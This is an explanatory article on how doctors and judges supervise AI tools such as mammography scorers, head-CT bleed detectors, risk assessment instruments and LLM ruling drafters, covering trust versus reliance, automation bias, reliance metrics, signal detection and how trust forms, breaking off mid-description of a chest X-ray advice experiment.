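# Trust and human supervision of AI systems in medicine and justice

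## What supervising an AI system means in a clinic or a court

Human supervision of an AI system means that a professional checks what the system produces and decides whether to act on it. Hospitals use AI systems to find suspicious areas on scans, estimate a patient's risk and choose whose images a doctor reads first. Courts use formulas that score defendants, and some judges now use AI systems that summarise filings and draft rulings. A doctor or judge usually makes the final decision and, as the supervisor, can accept, change or reject the system's output. Whether supervision reduces harm depends on how often supervisors catch the system's errors and how often they reject correct output.

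A radiologist is reading screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that healthy women have at regular intervals, and one looks normal to her but has a high score from the AI tool. She can call the woman back for more tests, which means worry and perhaps a needless biopsy, or record the scan as normal and risk missing a cancer. The tool may have picked up a faint sign that she overlooked, a pattern that tends to precede cancer, or nothing at all. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026), an account of a research review led from the University of California, Los Angeles, notes that nobody yet knows how clinicians should respond to such a score when the image shows no abnormality. In one study the review covers, 39.4% of the women who developed a cancer between screenings had received an AI system's highest risk scores on their last mammogram before diagnosis. A high score may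 therefore be informative even when the image looks normal, but that percentage does not show how many healthy women received the same score.

A judge has a few minutes for a bail hearing. The file contains a high score from a risk assessment instrument, a formula or model that scores a person's likelihood of a future event such as rearrest. The defence lawyer describes a steady job and a sister who will drive the defendant to court, neither of which the formula takes into account. The judge has to decide how much those facts should count against the score and, like the radiologist, she has no correct answer to check her decision against.

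### What the supervisor sees, and when

A score like the judge's gives a supervisor very little to inspect, so she can only ask whether it fits the rest of what she knows. A marked image at least gives her a place to look. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, the system highlighted suspicious findings on the mammogram, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. An unmarked image is also an output, and a supervisor can wrongly accept it. A recommendation, such as recalling a patient or releasing a defendant on conditions, goes further than a score because somebody has already decided how much risk is too much.

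Drafted text, the newest kind of output, comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text. Half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County began testing one such tool, Learned Hand, in early 2026. It condenses hundreds of pages of motions and drafts tentative rulings in a style modeled on samples of the judge's own writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). A draft ruling contains many separate claims about facts, precedents and the result, and some can be right while others are wrong. A judge might correct a citation but miss a bad conclusion. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports a survey of 112 US federal judges, in which more than 60% had used a popular AI tool at least once in their judicial work and about 22% used one daily or weekly.

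An AI system's output can reach supervisors before or after they have formed a view, and the order matters. The Los Angeles court requires its judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that this may come too late, because even a law clerk's tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. In areas of law that he knows well, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides on his judgment first and then has an AI tool draft the ruling. Hochman's concern is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but it identifies a real difference between the two workflows, even though both end with a judge signing an AI draft.

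In another arrangement, the system acts automatically and people review its work afterwards, one case at a time or in bulk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of haemorrhage for each scan. An emergency doctor or radiologist uses those results immediately. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. If the hospital let the tool triage scans fully automatically, the senior radiologist and safety officer would do most of the supervising.

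A system can also sort cases, which determines how much human attention each one gets. In MASAI, the AI system sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so it both sorted and advised. A San Francisco clinic used Mirai, a score that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year, to choose patients for same-day reading. According to HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026), the score flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms, and 100 women accepted the faster service. Doctors found cancer at a rate of 60 per 1,000 in that group, against 2.3 per 1,000 among women the score had not flagged. The gap is large, but the higher rate represents only about six cancers, and the women in that group had chosen to take part.

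Gaube and colleagues reserve the term "human oversight" for deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and to intervene when necessary to reduce harm. They distinguish levels of ambition, the lowest being that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, as the overseer must spot bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding standard is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

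### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A doctor's trust in a tool does not by itself determine whether the doctor follows it, though people often talk as if it does. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. Trustworthiness is how capable the system actually is at the task. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. Lee and See called trust that exceeds it overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

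A doctor's trust in a tool, her reliance on it and the tool's actual reliability can all differ. Suppose an emergency doctor has distrusted the head-scan tool since she saw it miss a bleed. At three in the morning she has eleven patients waiting and no radiologist to call. The tool gives the next scan a very low probability of haemorrhage, and she sends the patient home. She has relied on the tool completely despite her low trust in it. Whether that was wise depends on how well the tool performs on scans of this type. If it is excellent on them, her distrust was misplaced, and the patient was lucky that she had no time to act on it. If the hospital has just bought a scanner that the tool handles badly, her distrust was justified but did not protect the patient.

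Lee and See explained such cases as a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and time all affect the outcome. In their own example, which is the reverse of the night shift, operators may trust an automatic aid and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

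More recent work supports separating trust from reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI systems but not how much they trusted them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, or may have to rely on one they do not trust. They conclude that questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately. However, 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, and many of the tasks concerned education, business or leisure. The distinction surely holds for doctors and judges too, but we cannot infer from these experiments how far trust and reliance diverge in a hospital or a courtroom.

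### Four outcomes and two tendencies

Once a supervisor has accepted or rejected an output, and supposing that somebody can establish whether it was right, there are four possibilities.

| | Supervisor accepts it | Supervisor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Appropriate reliance, in the broad sense, means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have several ways to measure this, and they do not all agree. A high success rate is not enough to show it. Raees and Papangelis observe that people who accept every output of an accurate system will perform well without exercising any judgment.

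Some invented figures show why accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones have to be counted together. Say a tool answers yes or no on 100 scans and gets 90 right. A doctor who never questions it also gets 90 right. A more critical colleague rejects eight of the ten wrong answers, but she also rejects twelve of the 90 right ones. She gets 78 plus 8, or 86, right, which is fewer than the doctor who accepts every answer, even though she caught most of the tool's errors. Her decisions could still be better overall if the eight errors she caught were missed haemorrhages and her twelve mistakes led only to unnecessary second scans, so the count alone does not determine which doctor a hospital should prefer.

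Two tendencies can lead supervisors to rely on an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and neglect evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Both are patterns of judgement, so a single mistake does not prove either. A radiologist who carefully studies a scan that a tool wrongly cleared and agrees with the tool has over-relied on it, but the cause may be a hard-to-read image rather than automation bias. A judge who sets aside a risk score shows algorithm aversion only if she would have accepted the same estimate from a person, such as an experienced probation officer.

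### Origins in aviation and process control

These problems are older than AI in medicine. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators lost much of the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

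*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic analysis of human supervision of automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the role, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

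The two halves of that job, watching and taking over, undermine each other. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost much of his skill. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Watching is also hard to sustain. She cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the growing number of jobs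 with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Bainbridge's hardest point is that if engineers install a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what basis a human can decide which of its decisions to accept. She called this an "impossible task". The operator can at best judge whether a decision looks broadly acceptable. She thought closer checking would require the computer to use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even if that made it less efficient.

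The argument applies only partly to clinics and courts. A radiologist who reads every scan herself still practises her skill, and a judge at a hearing has plenty to attend to. The argument applies best where the system does most of the work and errors are rare, as when software clears most of a screening queue. The point about knowledge does carry over, most directly to risk scores, because the usual reason for using a formula is that it should predict better than unaided judgment.

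In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use means voluntarily turning an automatic system on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or under-using it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers have ignored how rare the condition is. For example, if five women in 1,000 have cancer, and a tool catches all five but also flags 5% of the healthy ones, it produces about 50 false alarms for five true ones. A doctor who begins to ignore the alarms is responding to how often they are wrong, even though the tool has caught every cancer.

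Their fourth term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a function without properly considering how this affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse. A modern example would be a hospital that halves the reading time per scan because "the AI has already looked". It would be odd to blame only the radiologists for the resulting errors.

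### What medicine and justice add

A pilot's or plant operator's instruments often show a mistake within minutes, but a doctor may not learn of one for years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome of the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the standard two readers. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the trial showed that AI support was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. At these rates, if a radiologist reads scans from several thousand women, only a handful will return with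 a cancer that screening missed, and she may not find out until long after she has forgotten the scan.

A judge who detains a defendant may never learn whether she was right, because nobody can observe whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. The judge will hear about some of the people she should not have released, but not about those she jailed needlessly.

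The goals are also open to dispute. Everyone on a flight deck wants the aircraft to land safely, but a judge in a bail hearing has to weigh public safety and attendance at trial against the liberty of someone whom no court has convicted. A risk score estimates only the chance of one event, so she can accept it as accurate and still release the defendant without making an error. The table of four outcomes works for the estimate, which later events could in principle confirm, but much less well for a recommendation to detain, because two careful judges can disagree about that on the same facts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same difficulty for personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. Medicine has milder versions of the problem, such as deciding how many healthy women a screening programme should recall to find one more cancer.

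Finally, the supervisor is personally answerable for the result. In March 2026 a California appellate court reprimanded a trial judge who had signed an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports the case from a conference talk by Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego, who took it as notice that signing AI-generated work unchecked is grounds for discipline. Such a rule gives judges a strong reason to read what they sign, but no extra time to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

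## How to tell whether reliance is appropriate

To tell whether its doctors supervise the head-scan tool well, a hospital has to know who was right when a doctor and the tool disagreed, and what the doctor did next. The hospital can easily count how often its doctors agree with the tool, and it can survey them on how much they trust it, but neither measure shows how well they supervise it.

### Why agreement rates and trust surveys mislead

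*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of ten yes-or-no decisions to show that the same agreement rate can lead to very different results. The system gets seven right, and the person follows it seven times, an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three correct ones, only four are right.

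They also reworked the results of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues. Its participants followed about 86% of the recommendations of a system that was right about 67% of the time. The participants overrode the system correctly in 4.1% of cases and wrongly in 10%. Their final accuracy was 61.5%, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

The accuracy of the final decisions is more informative than how often the supervisor agrees with the system, but in a small trial it can overstate the supervisor's skill. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who chose at random which seven of the ten recommendations to follow would have an 18% chance of being more accurate than the system.

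Answers to trust surveys have some connection with behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Trust and behaviour can also change by different amounts. Of the six studies reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), only one (Klingbeil and colleagues, 2024) deliberately exposed people to the system's errors and measured what they did afterwards. Participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance. A hospital that surveyed its doctors after a week of AI errors might therefore conclude that they had become more careful when they were still accepting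 nearly as much of the system's advice as before.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that look only at disagreements. The supervisor first decides alone, then sees the system's output, then makes a final decision. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are:

RAIR = cases where the supervisor switched to the system's right answer ÷ all cases where the supervisor was first wrong and the system right

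RSR = cases where the supervisor kept her own right answer ÷ all cases where the supervisor was first right and the system wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A doctor who always defers to the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never changes her mind has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

Without a record of the doctor's first decision, nobody can tell whether the tool led her to abandon a correct diagnosis or she would have missed the bleed anyway. RAIR and RSR leave out cases where her first decision matched the tool's advice, because her final answer then doesn't show whether she relied on the tool or on her own judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures to initial disagreements for the same reason. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 experiments, ignores the first decision. If she misses a bleed on her own and the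 tool misses it too, this method counts her as over-relying, while RAIR and RSR exclude the case. Two research teams using different methods could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same doctors.

Asking people for a first decision may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may become attached to an answer once they have given it, which would lower RAIR. In many workplaces the system's output is already on the screen when the supervisor opens the case, so rates from a two-step experiment only approximate how supervisors would behave there.

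In their own experiment, about 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the system. These explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Stated trust, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a survey of trust would not have detected the change in behaviour. Across participants, higher trust went with higher RAIR but lower RSR.

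Without explanations, participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study switched to the system's answer in about 30% of the cases where it could correct them (the RAIR) and about 28% of those where it could mislead them. Schemmer and colleagues read the other 72% (the RSR) as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest that participants were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, the rates were 39% and 31%, a larger but still small difference. The task was very hard, with people working alone right only about 55% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence of how professionals would behave.

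### A worked example

Suppose the head-scan tool answers yes or no and is right in 90% of cases. A doctor reading alone is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to misread the scans the tool gets wrong than any others. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of cases. Only the tool is right in 18%, and only the doctor is right in 8%. In the remaining 2%, both are wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, they give the same one and nothing signals the mistake.

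They disagree in 26% of cases, and the tool is right in 18 out of every 26 of those, or 69%. If the doctor keeps her answer whenever the tool confirms it, then:

Final accuracy = 0.72 + 0.18 × RAIR + 0.08 × RSR

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates at about 0.65 among 46 physicians in dermatology. With both rates set at 0.65, the pair would be right in 88.9% of cases, much better than the doctor alone and slightly worse than the tool alone. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 85%, so the doctor has some ability to tell when the tool is wrong. But because the tool is right in most disagreements, she still overrides it wrongly more often (6.3% of cases) than correctly (5.2%).

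According to Schemmer and colleagues, the pair beats the system only if RSR, multiplied by the number of cases where the person is first right and the system wrong, exceeds (1 − RAIR) multiplied by the number of cases where the person is first wrong and the system right. This means that more than half of the person's overrides must be correct. In this example, if RAIR and RSR are equal, both must exceed 69%. Perfect judgment in every disagreement would raise the pair's accuracy to 98%.

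The doctor's and the tool's errors are often not independent, since a blurred scan may cause both to err. The table shows the effects of more overlap between their errors and of a better tool. Throughout, the doctor is right 80% of the time and both her rates stay at 0.65.

| | Both wrong | They disagree | Tool right when they disagree | Pair's accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
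| **Tool 90%, independent errors** | 2% | 26% | 69% | 88.9% | 98% |
| **Tool 90%, overlapping errors** | 6% | 18% | 78% | 87.7% | 94% |
| **Tool 90%, doctor shares all its errors** | 10% | 10% | 100% | 86.5% | 90% |
| **Tool 95%, independent errors** | 1% | 23% | 83% | 91.0% | 99% |

As the errors overlap more, the doctor has fewer chances to correct the tool. In the third row she has none, so every override is a mistake. The doctor and the tool also initially agree more often, in 90% of cases instead of 74%, so a hospital that tracked only agreement would think that things had improved.

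When the tool's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the doctor and tool together gain only about two percentage points. Her overrides now make the pair four points less accurate than the tool alone, up from one, although she is no worse at her job. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a limit on overrides that does not depend on the doctor's skill. If a tool is right 90% of the time, anyone who overrides more than 20% of its outputs must end up less accurate than the tool. The limit falls to 10% for a tool that is right 95% of the time.

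In practice, RAIR and RSR would probably change as the tool improved. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people tended to over-rely on highly capable systems and under-rely on weaker ones. A better tool might therefore raise RAIR and lower RSR.

### Sensitivity and the readiness to object

A doctor may catch more of an AI tool's errors by getting better at recognising them or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

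Every output looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Wrong ones tend to look more suspicious than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the groups. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which she objects. If H is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects and F the share of right outputs that she rejects, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

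c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A negative c means she is quick to object. Sensitivity depends partly on what she has the chance to notice, and Gaube and colleagues point out that a poor interface or too little viewing time can hide the relevant cues.

For the disagreements in the worked example, H equals RSR and F equals 1 − RAIR. This is a simplification because it treats all disagreements as equally hard. With RSR and RAIR both at 0.65, the doctor rejects 65% of wrong outputs and 35% of right ones, so d′ is 0.77 and c is zero.

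Now suppose the hospital emails its doctors to warn them that the tool makes mistakes, but doesn't identify which scans it gets wrong. The warning makes the doctor more suspicious of every output without helping her tell wrong ones from right ones. If she now rejects 80% of the wrong outputs, then with d′ unchanged she must also reject about 53% of the right ones, and the pair's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 86.9%. If the hospital counts only the errors she catches, it will miss this drop and conclude that the email helped.

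She could also move her criterion the other way and object only when an output looks very suspicious. At the same d′, she might reject 25% of wrong outputs and fewer than 8% of right ones. The pair would then be right in 90.7% of cases, slightly more often than the tool, even though she is no better at spotting its errors. If training doubled d′, a neutral criterion would raise both rates to 78% and accuracy to 92.3%. A warning can also raise sensitivity if it is specific, for example that the patient moved during this scan and that the tool reads such scans badly.

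Some experiments on explanations fit a shifted criterion. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only listed influential features, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, but people seem to have become more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The effect of explanations on following advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that participants had learned to tell the two apart.

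In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs check restaurant recommendations, with the evidence of any error always in view. The models caught over 99% of the errors, but they rejected more correct recommendations when these came with a longer account of the supposed checking. In the most susceptible model, false rejections rose from 58% to 96%. People may well react differently to such accounts, but the same test would work on them. Supervisors would review both correct and wrong outputs, and researchers would count how often they rejected each.

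### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every error has counted the same, but missing a haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means acting when the patient does not have the condition, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, or failing to act when the patient does. Each is the extra harm compared with the right decision. If the probability of the condition is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The doctor should act when not acting would cost more:

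p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as a needless scan, a doctor should order a second scan when the probability of a bleed is above 1/20, or 5%. Suppose the tool reports "no bleed" and, taking everything else into account, the doctor puts the probability at 8%. The tool is probably right, but she should still order the scan because 8% is above the threshold. If she does so for 100 such patients, about 92 will turn out not to have had a bleed, and a table that compares her decisions with the tool's answers will count those cases as under-reliance. Given what she knew, she was right to override the tool in all of them. Researchers who score overrides without considering how bad each kind of error is can therefore mistake sensible caution for algorithm aversion. The worse a missed bleed is compared with a needless scan,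 the more readily she should object when the tool reports no bleed.

The formula requires an accurate probability, so that about eight in 100 patients given 8% have the condition. It also requires a judgement of how bad one error is relative to the other, which is much harder to settle in court. If a judge considers needless detention three times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested, she should detain only when the probability of rearrest exceeds 75%. If an instrument recommends detention at 30% or above, its designers have in effect treated the rearrest as more than twice as bad as the needless detention, roughly the reverse of this judge's view.

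### Should a doctor defer, scrutinise or collaborate?

One proposal is that a doctor should choose how to work with a tool based on how accurate each of them is and how much their errors overlap. She would defer to a tool that is much more accurate than she is and shares most of her errors. She would scrutinise a less accurate tool and keep her own answer unless she found a reason to change it. She would collaborate with a tool that is about as accurate as she is but makes different errors, giving real weight to both opinions.

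Judged only by average accuracy, the proposal holds up fairly well. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, and she is also wrong in four out of five of the cases the tool gets wrong. She could then correct the tool in at most 1% of cases, so deferring to it loses very little accuracy. Now suppose both are right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. If she follows the tool in 65% of the cases where only it is right, and keeps her own answer in 65% of the cases where only she is right, her final accuracy is 88.8%, well above the 85% either reaches alone. If the tool is right only 75% of the time, the same rates give 84.9%, so its advice doesn't improve on her own 85%.

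The proposal leaves out whether the doctor can recognise the tool's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors from random ones, which show no pattern that a person could detect. If a tool's errors are all random, judging case by case doesn't help, and the most accurate policy is to follow whichever of the doctor and the tool does better on average. For example, two tools might both be right 90% of the time, but one makes most of its errors on images from a new scanner. The doctor can check that tool closely on the new scanner and defer to it on the others, which she can't do with a tool whose errors are random. A rule based on overall accuracy treats the two tools alike. It also ignores how serious each error is, and the 1% of cases in which a doctor could correct an excellent tool might be the ones with haemorrhages.

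The choice therefore suits a hospital setting up a workflow better than a doctor looking at a single scan. The hospital would need scans that its doctors had read before seeing the tool's answer, along with diagnoses confirmed later. It would need many such scans, because only 8% of cases in the worked example, or about 40 out of 500, count towards RSR. If it then told its doctors to defer to the tool, it would have to keep collecting some independent readings to detect when a new scanner or software update had made that advice wrong.

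## How trust forms before the supervisor has seen the system work

A hospital that has just bought the head-scan tool has no record of how it performs there, but its doctors have to decide from the first day how much weight to give the tool's answers. A judge whose court has just adopted a risk score has to make the same decision about the score. *Acceptance, initial trust formation, and human biases in artificial intelligence*, a 2022 article about clinicians, describes trust at this stage as the result of assumptions and quick inferences from limited information.

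### What a system does, how it works and why it was built

Lee and See sorted the information that people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it for that purpose. The table gives examples of what a supervisor might want to know under each heading.

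| | Head-scan tool | Court risk score |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | How many bleeds does it find, and how many false alarms does it raise? | How many people with this score go on to be rearrested? |
| **Process** | Does it respond to blood on the scan or to something that happens to go with it, such as the type of scanner? | Which facts count, and how heavily? |
| **Purpose** | Did the designers mean it to put urgent scans first or to rule out a bleed? | Did the designers have bail decisions in mind or the planning of probation? |

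People use what they know about one foundation of trust to fill gaps in another. A judge who learns that a formula counts only age, past arrests and missed court dates can infer that a defendant's new job won't change the result. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be robust when it rests on several of these foundations and can be volatile when it rests on only one. A doctor who knows only a tool's advertised accuracy has little reason to keep trusting it after its first bad miss.

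Trust may well begin with the system's purpose. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it, and its predictability mattered only later. This reversed the order some researchers had expected, in which trust in machines would grow as it does between people, starting with predictability and ending with faith. An email introducing "a tool to catch missed bleeds" could have the same effect on doctors, who would approve of the aim before they knew whether the tool achieved it. A judge who suspects that officials bought a risk score to save money may distrust it even if it is accurate. Software has no motives, so trusting its purpose means trusting the people who designed or chose it.

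### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See also described three ways people turn such information into trust. One is analysis, as when a judge reads a validation study and weighs the instrument's error rates against the harm of each error. Lee and See doubted that people do this often, since even experts seldom make conscious calculations.

Forming trust by analogy takes less effort. People trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the education and regulation behind the profession. In the same way, a doctor may trust the tool as she trusts other approved medical devices. This works while conditions are normal, but knowing that the tool is an approved device doesn't help her judge how it will perform on an unusual patient or with a new scanner.

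Lee and See argue that feeling influences the other two more than they influence it, because feeling affects what information people look for and how they interpret it. They quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerisation took him away from them. A radiologist who is used to scrolling through every image might feel similarly uncomfortable with a bare percentage, even an accurate one.

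Trust formed in these ways is also likely to be too general. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A tool that finds large bleeds reliably may miss thin ones close to the skull, but it will probably be known as "good at bleeds".

### The person, the moment and the system

Two doctors can hear the same things about a tool and trust it to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir's model, which *Trust in automated vehicles* summarises, allows for this by dividing trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, and it varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including how confident the person feels at that moment. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*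 notes that learned trust has an initial part, which people have before they use the system, and a dynamic part, which forms as they use it.

Suppose one emergency doctor is disposed to like new technology and another to be wary of it. Both attend a demonstration in which the head-scan tool finds a bleed that a consultant missed, and their initial learned trust rises. On a night shift, the wary doctor may trust the tool more than her enthusiastic colleague does at noon, because she is less sure of her own reading. A judge's trust in a risk score can vary in similar ways. She may dislike formulas in general but have heard good things about this one at a training day, and she may rely on it most for charges she rarely sees.

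People who are inclined to trust machines are not necessarily poor supervisors. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured how complacent people were about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent participants detected 53.4% of its failures, and the others detected 18.7%. This is a surprising result from a single laboratory experiment, but it gives hospitals a reason not to assume that their most sceptical doctors will be the best at checking a tool.

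### What the first day's cues are worth

Regulatory clearance is the most official cue. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that by 2023 more than 190 AI products for radiology carried the CE mark, required for sale in the European Union, and almost 100 of them had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Few studies had examined how these products affected doctors' diagnoses or patients in ordinary clinical use, and the results were inconclusive. One likely reason is that developers evaluate the software alone, whereas hospitals use it with a doctor. Clearance is therefore a reason to think a tool can do its stated job, but a weak guide to how well the doctors in a particular hospital will perform with it.

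The vendor's accuracy claim can be true and still mislead. Suppose a tool flags 90% of scans with a bleed and clears 90% of those without one. In an emergency department where 20% of the patients scanned have a bleed, 69% of its alarms will be correct. In a clinic where only 2% do, about 16% will be. The 90% rates may also change with a different scanner or different patients, so a hospital needs to test the tool on its own cases.

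Colleagues' opinions affect trust. *Implementing AI in healthcare*, a 2023 review, lists the opinion of important others among the influences on trust in medical AI. Lee and See describe an experiment on warning signals in which false alarms made people slower to respond, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Still, a colleague who has compared the tool's answers with later diagnoses at the same hospital may be the best source a doctor has on her first day, because the patients and the scanner are the same. His opinion is much less useful if he just likes the tool, so she should ask him what it is based on.

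Similarly, an employer's endorsement is evidence of how well a tool performs locally if the hospital ran it in the background on its own scans before switching it on. An endorsement from a committee that chose the tool from a brochure adds nothing to the vendor's claim, although it may feel like a second opinion.

Fluent prose is probably the worst guide to whether a system deserves trust. Lee and See cite research in which the phrase "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant computer users and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones, though neither wording showed whether the advice was good. An LLM can describe an invented precedent as smoothly as a real one. HackerNoon reports that in June 2025 a senior judge in England warned that lawyers who relied on fictitious AI-generated case law could face criminal sanctions. Her warning accompanied a judgment on two cases in which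 lawyers had submitted such material.

### X-ray advice labelled "AI" or "radiologist"

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters to doctors if advice comes from a machine or a person. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short case history, a set of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong.

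Human experts prepared all the advice in the experiment, but some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Participants rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again.

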